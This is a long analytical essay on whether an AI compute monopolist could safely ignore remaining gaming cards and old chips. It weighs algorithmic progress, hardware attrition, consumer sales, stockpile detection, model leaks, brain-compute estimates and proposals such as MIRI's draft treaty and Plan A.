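A newsletter from Epoch AI explains why the range is so wide. Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and tests of ability become too easy after a few years, so each estimate relies on only a few AI models. The statistical models also tend to assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is false and could make the measured rate several times too high. The newsletter's best guess is still 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

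Evidence also suggests a much lower figure at small scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. With improvements from other studies included, they could explain a gain in compute efficiency of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or at most 1.5-fold a year.

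They attribute most of the larger gains to a few inventions that help more as compute grows. The main one is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI calculates from their results, in its newsletter, that a modern transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an older design when training used 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a group with a small cluster gains less from new methods than a company with a large one.

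That would help a monopolist, but the experiments are a weak basis for relying on it. The largest model had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a model that fits on a good gaming card. The experiments also didn't cover gains from better data, which may be a large part of the total, according to the newsletter. One way to get better data is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Anyone with an existing open-weight model could do this, though it mostly helps a small model approach the larger one, not surpass it.

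People who only run models have benefited too. The table shows scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for five models that fit on a 24-gigabyte RTX 3090 at 4 bits per parameter. The original GPT-4 scored 126.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 107 |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 131 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145 |

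The best score on the same card rose by about 12 points a year. Each score is uncertain by several points, but the overall rise is much larger. A monopolist that stopped other companies from training new models would slow this improvement.

### A model with no new sales

Suppose that no one sells any more chips, and that a share d of the stock disappears each year. The remaining stock is 1 − d times as large. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a particular capability falls by the factor g. The number of times the whole stock could supply that capability therefore changes each year by:

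**g × (1 − d)**

If g × (1 − d) is above 1, the stock of chips can do more each year even though it is shrinking. For example, if the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year (g = 3) and 20% of the chips are lost each year (d = 20%), the result is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A stock that could train that model 100 times this year could train it 240 times next year. After five years, about a third of the chips would be left, but they could train it about 8,000 times.

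If g is 1.5, the number of possible training runs is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 each year, so the 100 runs would become about 250 after five years. At that value of g, the number would fall only if more than a third of the chips disappeared each year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | 5% of chips lost a year | 10% lost | 20% lost | 30% lost | Loss at which the problem starts to shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
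| 1 (no progress) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Any loss |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 33% |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.70 | 2.40 | 2.10 | 67% |
| 10 | 9.50 | 9.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 | 90% |

The failure rates for Titan and the H100 fit the first two columns of losses, so assuming a 20% loss already favors the monopolist. Refusing to repair anything might change the result if g is low. If g is 1.5, the problem starts to shrink when about 3.3% of the hardware fails each month, which is within the range that IBM reported. If g is 3, almost 9% would have to fail each month.

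Progress also weakens any fixed limit on unregistered hardware. The largest cluster that could escape registration under the MIRI draft treaty has 16 H100-equivalents and would need two years for a banned training run. If g were 3, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 27 days three years later. If g were 1.5, it would need about seven months. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, expects in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments would have to keep lowering the limits. He thinks control of compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

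A rough calculation shows how far off that might be for a model as capable as the original GPT-4, used here only as a unit of measurement. If an RTX 4090 sustains a fifth of its rated speed, as assumed earlier, it performs about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, or a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Counting from GPT-4's release in 2023, the gap would close in about 2027 if g were 10, in 2031 if it were 3, and in 2045 if it were 1.5.

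### What the model leaves out

The calculation for a single card ignores memory. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a card with 24 gigabytes can train a model with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether a model that small could match GPT-4 on the full range of tasks. Better methods reduce the arithmetic faster than they reduce the memory needed, and the memory on a card already sold is usually fixed. The growth model therefore overstates how fast the problem grows for scattered gaming cards. It is more accurate for data-centre chips, which have more memory and fast links.

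Electricity is another omission. Old chips use more electricity than new ones for the same work, which raises costs and makes a hidden cluster easier to find. But on a given chip, a training run that needs a third as much compute needs about a third as much electricity. Electricity would therefore limit rivals most in the early years of a freeze.

The model also assumes that chips fail at a constant rate, but on Titan many failures came at around three and a half years, and spare parts would become scarcer over time. If a stock lost 5% a year for three years and then 40% a year as parts ran out, 31% of the chips would remain after five years. With g at 1.5, they could still supply a given capability 2.3 times as often as the original stock could at the start, but that multiple would be falling by 10% a year. With g at 3, the multiple would be 75 and still rising.

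Finally, the model treats the stock as a single pool, but a rival can use only the chips it can gather, and a monopolist might find some of those each year. Chips that the monopolist seizes or buys count towards d, as broken ones do. Steady searches and purchases could therefore raise d well above the rate of physical failure, at least for large clusters.

### Freezing research as well as chips

A monopolist that froze chip production but left research alone would probably see the problem grow. For attrition alone to shrink it, the yearly progress factor g would have to stay below 1 ÷ (1 − d), where d is the share of chips that disappear each year. That limit is about 1.11 if 10% of chips disappear each year and about 1.05 if 5% do. Halving g from 3 to 1.5 would not be nearly enough.

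A chip freeze might itself help slow rivals' algorithmic progress. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the most important past advances. Gundlach and colleagues likewise suggest that growth in compute, rather than a steady stream of inventions, may explain most of the measured progress. If so, rivals whose hardware was shrinking would make fewer discoveries and benefit less from those they made.

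But the monopolist would presumably keep doing research on its own growing stock of chips. Each method that leaked would make old hardware elsewhere more useful. To keep its lead, a company would therefore have to stop publishing its methods and guard against spies and departing staff. A method is harder to guard than a model's parameters, because an employee can remember it.

Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme that recruited them might attract attention. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments might refuse to let anyone inspect classified projects. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring researchers will achieve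 much less. Barnett has an international agreement in mind, but foreign scientists would have less reason to cooperate with a monopolist that continued its own research.

Even with no progress, a stock of chips that lost 5% a year would take 45 years to fall to a tenth of its original size.

### If consumer sales continue

The calculation so far assumes that all sales have stopped, including those of gaming cards, PCs and phones. A monopolist would be more likely to stop only sales of data-centre accelerators. Consumers would then keep adding better hardware to the existing stock.

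Epoch AI compared 24 AI chips and found that performance per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.37 a year, which doubles it in a little over two years. The estimate uses a single price for many of the chips, so it misses later discounts. It also covers only data-centre chips, and consumer hardware has improved unevenly. Nvidia's top gaming card had 24 gigabytes of memory in 2020 and 32 in 2025, a rise of about 7% a year.

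Machines with shared memory avoid this limit. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that went on sale in October 2025 for about $4,000, has 128 gigabytes. AMD makes a chip for PCs and laptops that supports the same amount. Both read memory at about a seventh of the speed of an RTX 5090.

The extra memory has helped only a little. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, one that fits in 16 gigabytes of memory and one that needs more than 60. The larger model scored 141 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and the smaller one 137, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so it gains four points in three or four months.

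A memory shortage has recently slowed shipments of consumer hardware. AI data centres are taking a growing share of the world's memory production, which has made graphics cards and complete PCs more expensive. In *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (2026), Peddie reports that shipments of desktop cards fell by 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026, when they normally rise by 13.6%. If they had risen as usual, manufacturers would have shipped about 2.9 million more cards. Some of the missing sales had happened earlier, because buyers who expected higher prices bought in late 2025 or early 2026. Peddie adds that manufacturers may stop increasing the memory on each card for a while.

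The shortage helps a monopolist by reducing the number of new cards entering the stock, but it also leads people to keep their old ones for longer. The shortage might end if the monopolist closed the accelerator factories, because memory makers would have spare capacity and would look for other customers. A ban on new accelerators could then lead to cheaper gaming cards with more memory, unless the monopolist restricted memory production too.

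The next table adds new sales to the model. It starts with the earlier estimate of 9.7 million H100-equivalents in desktop graphics cards, removes 20% of the stock each year and adds 45 million new cards a year, close to the number sold in 2025. The last two columns show how many times more often the stock could supply a given capability after five years.

| New cards | Stock after five years (H100-equivalents) | Increase if g = 1.5 | Increase if g = 3 |
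|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 million | 2.5 times | 80 times |
| 45 million a year, averaging 0.05 of an H100 | 10.7 million | 8.4 times | 270 times |
| 45 million a year, averaging 0.1 of an H100 | 18.3 million | 14 times | 460 times |

The middle row assumes that new cards are no faster than the ones people already own. Even then, sales replace everything that attrition removes. The last row is probably more accurate for cards sold today, though sales may fall further. But if g is 3, progress in methods matters far more over five years than whether sales continue.

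A ban on new gaming cards alone would be fairly cheap. At $500 each, 45 million cards cost about $22 billion a year, whereas customers spent about $150 billion on accelerators in the first half of 2026, on the estimates in the buyback section. But a ban on cards would push buyers towards PCs with shared memory. People buy roughly 250 million PCs and more than a billion phones each year, so a ban that covered both would block more than $500 billion in yearly sales, at an assumed $700 per PC and $350 per phone. It would also harm users far more than a ban on accelerators, which would directly affect far fewer buyers. Hospitals, schools and most businesses would gradually lose the machines they work with.

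A monopolist could instead limit the memory in consumer devices. Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters to prevent distributed training, and a limit on each device would follow the same logic. A cap of 16 gigabytes would leave most games playable, though it would annoy video editors and engineers. The cap would become less effective as small models improved. The smaller of OpenAI's two models already fits under it and scores about 11 points higher than the original GPT-4.

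## Could a monopolist safely ignore what is left?

A memory cap would do nothing about devices already sold, so a monopolist might ask whether it needs to control consumer hardware at all. Aarne and Petrie concede that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker at AI than its data-centre chips. They still think an international authority could probably exempt them, for four main reasons:

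- Somebody would notice a stockpile. Intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would soon detect a state or large company using gaming cards on a large scale, and a buyer who wanted a large share of the world's cards would attract attention.
- People with a few cards could fine-tune and run models, but they would not have the parameters of powerful ones, because security hardware would keep those inside approved data centres.
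- A recall would probably be impractical, and limits on new sales would achieve little while the old cards remained.
- Whoever has the most compute will have the most capable AI, and can use it to protect everyone else.

The exemption depends on governments making reasonable efforts to prevent stockpiling and to make the cards less useful for large-scale computing. One cheap method would be a small tax on chips that can run any software or connect to one another at high speed, so that most new devices would resemble game consoles.

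A recall would be difficult, which is a reason not to attempt one, but that doesn't make the remaining cards safe. It would also be easier if the monopolist wanted only the fastest cards, which are few and would be fairly cheap to buy. The case for ignoring consumer hardware therefore rests on the other three reasons.

### Leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why developers with the most compute should stay ahead even as AI gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such savings let more people afford a given level of performance (the "access effect") and let each developer train a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous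 ones, and smaller developers reach them later.

If both sides use the same methods and their compute stays constant, the delay is:

**delay in years = log (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log g**

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 4.2 years behind if the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, and two years behind if it falls by a factor of 10. Pilz and colleagues want leaders to use this time to test their models, warn governments and build defences. A leading developer could, for example, find and fix security flaws before weaker models could exploit them.

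A monopoly should lengthen the delay. In the model by Pilz and colleagues, followers benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. A monopolist could remove the first benefit by stopping chip sales and reduce the second by keeping its methods secret, while its own stock of chips kept growing.

A monopolist's lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute gains almost nothing at that task. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, followers will eventually do it as well as the leader.

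### Would anyone notice a stockpile, and could they stop it?

Aarne and Petrie think there are probably too few gaming cards in the world for a successful stockpile. The earlier estimates suggest there are enough. A million RTX 4090s could repeat Grok 4's training in three months, and that is only about half a percent of the desktop cards in use, so the obstacle is gathering them without being noticed.

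A more recent estimate is that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. It comes from Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to track each other's AI chips and slow AI development together. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, published the plan in 2026 as *AI 2040*. The blogger Scott Alexander reports the estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) and argues that even the Chinese government could not enlist that many devices in secret.

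That is reassuring about devices that stay with their owners, but it offers little reassurance about a warehouse of the fastest cards, because the buyer needs far fewer of them and can connect them with proper cables.

Detection also helps only if the monopolist can act on it. Aarne and Petrie assume that governments have joined an agreement and would mostly keep to it in good faith, since they could expect retaliation for cheating. A rival government that had never accepted the monopoly might gather gaming cards openly on its own territory. The monopolist would then have to resort to sanctions, sabotage or war, or let the cluster run.

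### If powerful models get out

Small owners are less dangerous if they can't obtain powerful models, but keeping models from them is difficult. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need to compromise only one protected device to extract a model, so the protection has to work on every chip that holds the parameters for as long as the model remains dangerous.

A stolen frontier model the size of Amazon Ergo would at first be usable only by people with servers or several expensive shared-memory machines, not by everyone with a gaming PC. But those people could use it to generate training data for smaller models, which would then spread to people with ordinary graphics cards.

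Companies also deliberately release the parameters of some models, called open-weight models. Alexander reports that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026 over fears that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic added safeguards. Users can remove such safeguards from an open-weight model, and Alexander expected open-weight models to match Fable within six to twelve months if trends held.

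The monopoly's timing therefore matters a great deal. Open-weight models have recently lagged frontier models by about four months, so a monopolist that waited until a frontier model was clearly dangerous would have about that long to stop the release of an open-weight equivalent. After a release, it could no longer count on people with small amounts of hardware lacking the model's parameters.

People may be able to train some dangerous models without a leak. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. They worry that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. One RTX 4090 running at a fifth of its rated speed could do 10²⁰ FLOP in two and a half weeks. The person training the model would still need suitable data and expertise, which may be easier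 for a monopolist to restrict than the graphics card.

### When being ahead doesn't help

Even if the monopolist keeps its lead, weaker models could still be dangerous. Rank matters most in share trading or a lawsuit, where the side with the better model has the advantage, but a new disease is no less deadly because somebody else owns a better model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. That danger depends on what the rogue actor's model can do in absolute terms, unless somebody with a better model prevents the harm.

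In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that large, responsible organisations might have powerful AI under control and still fail to protect the world from careless people with weaker systems. The organisations might be unable to coordinate or might not try, or attackers might have a built-in advantage. He compares this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many clever people and powerful institutions could work to ban this research, but most don't.

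A monopolist would have less trouble coordinating than a dozen competing companies. But it would still need hospitals, software firms and governments around the world to adopt its defences, and some would distrust anything it sent them.

How well a lead protects people also varies by field. In computer security, a better model can find a flaw first, and a repair is very easy to copy once written. Biology may favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had designed. They conclude that in such fields governments may have to restrict the spread of the capability itself.

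In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme case in which physicists discover that anyone can make a nuclear weapon at home from simple materials. His hypothesis is that some future technology will be similarly destructive and easy to make, and that civilisation will then probably be devastated unless it develops much stronger policing and global governance. If AI on a gaming card were such a technology, a huge lead in compute would not be enough. The monopolist would have to stop nearly every attempt to misuse it, because a single success could be disastrous.

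Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of compute could turn out to be a serious threat. They still would not restrict gaming cards, because the old ones would remain in circulation and the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies with AI tools anyway. That is a reasonable argument against a costly, ineffective measure, but ignoring the cards might be the best option available and still be unsafe.

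### How little compute could very capable AI need?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the most capable AI needs a great deal of hardware. The human brain is a reason to doubt this, because it uses about 20 watts to do everything people can do.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. The method he trusts most starts with the brain's synapses, the connections through which nerve cells send signals called spikes:

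- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second
- at 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

Byrnes prefers the low end of both ranges, which gives at most 10¹⁴. He thinks even that is too high, because a program can do what nerve cells do without imitating them. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is vastly faster than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one RTX 4090 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. This estimate assumes that people have already invented the AI and spent a few years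 making it efficient.

The table compares these figures with the RTX 4090's rated 16-bit speed, about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The figure from Metaculus, a forecasting website, is the median of 108 forecasts that Byrnes quotes.

| Estimate | FLOP a second | RTX 4090s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, bottom of the main range | 10¹³ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
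| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 3 | 1 |
| Carlsmith, top of the main range | 10¹⁷ | 300 | 100 |
| Metaculus, January 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 900 | 300 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 3 million | 1 million |

Byrnes's and Carlsmith's estimates differ by a factor of ten, but this makes little difference to a monopolist because a hobbyist can buy three RTX 4090s almost as easily as one. If the Metaculus estimate is right, someone would need a room full of cards, which a monopolist has some chance of finding.

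Besides fast arithmetic, such a system would need enough memory and fast access to it. Byrnes estimates that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on the card. Reading that information fast enough may be harder. One reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* on the Alignment Forum objected that only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, and that GPUs run such circuits very differently. A graphics card has to fetch information from memory before using it, whereas the brain stores it where it is used. If each of 10¹⁴ operations a second needed one new byte from memory, the card would have to read 100 terabytes a second, about a hundred times faster than an RTX 4090 can. Better software might reuse each byte many times, but nobody has written that software for a brain-like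 AI.

Training is another obstacle. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to identify a picture but took a billion times as much to train. People seem to learn far more efficiently. A brain that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years would do about 10²⁴ in total, a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. One RTX 4090 running at a fifth of its rated speed would take 480 years to do that many operations, and 48 cards would take ten. On Byrnes's lower estimate of the brain's speed, the 48 cards would take one year.

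Even if one gaming card could run such an AI, the card's owner would probably have to get the trained model from somebody with more hardware. A monopolist could try to stop that person from training the model or passing it on. But the MIRI draft treaty would leave collections of up to about 48 RTX 4090s unregistered, so that person might still have only a fairly small collection.

Somebody would also have to invent the method, and nobody knows how much compute that would take. One reply in the discussion in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that sudden improvements in AI design that work with far less compute than the frontier have been rare. The previous section's evidence that most past advances needed large experiments supports this. Byrnes counters that people run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or university group could find a better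 approach first. Modern AI also has a short history, which makes it hard to rule out a rare event. A production freeze would probably delay such a discovery but not make it impossible, particularly if the work was mostly theoretical.

### What each aim could tolerate

A monopolist that only wants to stay ahead could ignore almost all the remaining hardware. If the five big American cloud companies' stock of chips at the end of 2025 grew 2.6-fold a year for three years, all the desktop graphics cards in the world would equal only 4% of it. The remaining danger to the lead would be a rival finding a much better algorithm, which could help it more than collecting old cards would.

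A monopolist that wants to prevent any rival frontier system could not tolerate a warehouse of about 240,000 RTX 4090s, which could repeat Grok 4's training in a year. If the frontier keeps moving, the number of cards it can tolerate rises, because a copy of Grok 4 soon stops being a frontier model. If the monopolist instead wants to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, that number falls. With g at 3, about 9,000 cards could train a system as capable as Grok 4 in a year, three years later. They would draw around 4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

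Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a system in which the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in audited sites. If China had 2 million H100-equivalents, its rough total at the end of 2025, up to 30,000 could be elsewhere. At half their peak 8-bit speed, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training in about six months. That is tolerable under Plan A because the monitored data centres keep improving, so a secret project of that size falls further behind each year. It could take the lead if everyone else had stopped.

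A monopolist that wants to prevent every dangerous use can ignore the least hardware. It could still ignore ordinary gaming PCs as long as training a dangerous model took a large cluster and nobody had leaked or released such a model. Once a dangerous model that fits on one graphics card was in circulation, no recall of cards would be thorough enough to prevent every dangerous use.

### The argument over eight chips

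A monopolist could limit how much consumer hardware each owner may have, a middle option between ignoring it and collecting it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, suggests that the world start monitoring anyone with more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Many readers took this as a plan to police private computers.

The book's website answers them in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. It concedes that the proposal would do this and that the loss of freedom is real. But it argues that nobody knows how large a safe data centre can be, and that setting the limit too high could kill everyone, while setting it too low would hamper a few people's projects. Few individuals would notice the limit, since nine H100s cost at least $270,000.

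Eight H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about 2,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training, so the limit only makes sense as a precaution against much better algorithms. The argument from unequal costs doesn't justify eight in particular, because it would support a limit of four or one just as well. MIRI's proposals differ on the number. The website's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows 16 and says this is probably still safe for some time.

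The draft treaty says its definition of an AI chip may include hardware designed for other uses that works well for AI. If gaming cards count, an owner would reach the eight-chip limit with about 24 RTX 4090s or 154 RTX 3060s. A single gaming PC would be far below that limit. An internet café with 200 RTX 3060s would exceed it but would still be under the treaty's limit of 16.

As algorithms improve, a monopolist would have to lower the limit to keep the same protection. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the limit would have to fall from eight H100s to less than a third of one within three years, and a single RTX 4090 would then exceed it. If g is 1.5, that would take about eight years. A limit chosen because it affects almost nobody could therefore end up applying to millions of gamers.

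Plan A would treat consumers differently. Alexander says nobody would take away anyone's current laptop or phone. If the total computing power of consumer hardware were on course to double, which might happen by the mid-2030s, governments could tax new devices or require chips that can't train AI. Owners would pay more but would not need a licence. This works for Plan A because it is mainly meant to address large-scale training, but a tax on new devices would not stop people from running a dangerous model on an old one.

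### What a monopolist would have to control instead

The more consumer hardware a monopolist ignores, the more it has to rely on controlling models, research and people.

Models are the easiest of these to guard without watching the public. The monopolist could keep the parameters in a few secure data centres, vet the staff and limit the speed of outgoing connections. Copying a 550-gigabyte model would take 51 days at one megabit a second, compared with just over an hour at one gigabit. The monopolist would also have to end open-weight releases. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 without searching anyone's computer for old ones. It would also make companies publish their research, to spread power more widely by letting others with enough compute build comparable models. A monopolist could not adopt that requirement if it wanted to keep its methods secret.

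Control of research intrudes more on people's lives. The book's website calls for a research ban because people could study existing language models, learn how intelligence works and invent algorithms that need much less compute. In the debate about *AI 2040*, one reader proposed limiting access to advanced AI research to people with security clearances, with criminal penalties for sharing it. The reader pointed out that the United States has long restricted what experts can publish about military radar. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, was open to stricter rules but warned that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

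Barnett's suggestion of tracking researchers looks manageable for now, because Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. But if a theorist with a gaming PC could make a useful discovery, the monopolist would also have to track many mathematicians, neuroscientists and students. Inspectors could no longer check compliance by visiting data centres, and would have to find out what people were reading, writing and discussing.

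The most intrusive controls would apply to people who might misuse a model they already have. When someone uses an AI service over the internet, the company that runs it can see the conversation. Alexander recalls that OpenAI banned a user over violent messages, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The company decided not to, and months later the user killed eight people in Canada. When someone runs a model on their own graphics card, no company has a record of the conversation. The police would have to look for other signs, such as suspicious purchases of laboratory materials, or monitor the computer itself.

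Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules to the American rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. The comparison is fair while the controls apply to chip factories and data centres, but it would no longer fit if dangerous AI could run on a gaming PC. Byrnes thinks such AI would be ungovernable without extraordinary measures "like totalitarian-level surveillance". Bostrom's essay describes one form this surveillance could take, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings, and officials step in when it detects someone preparing a catastrophic attack.
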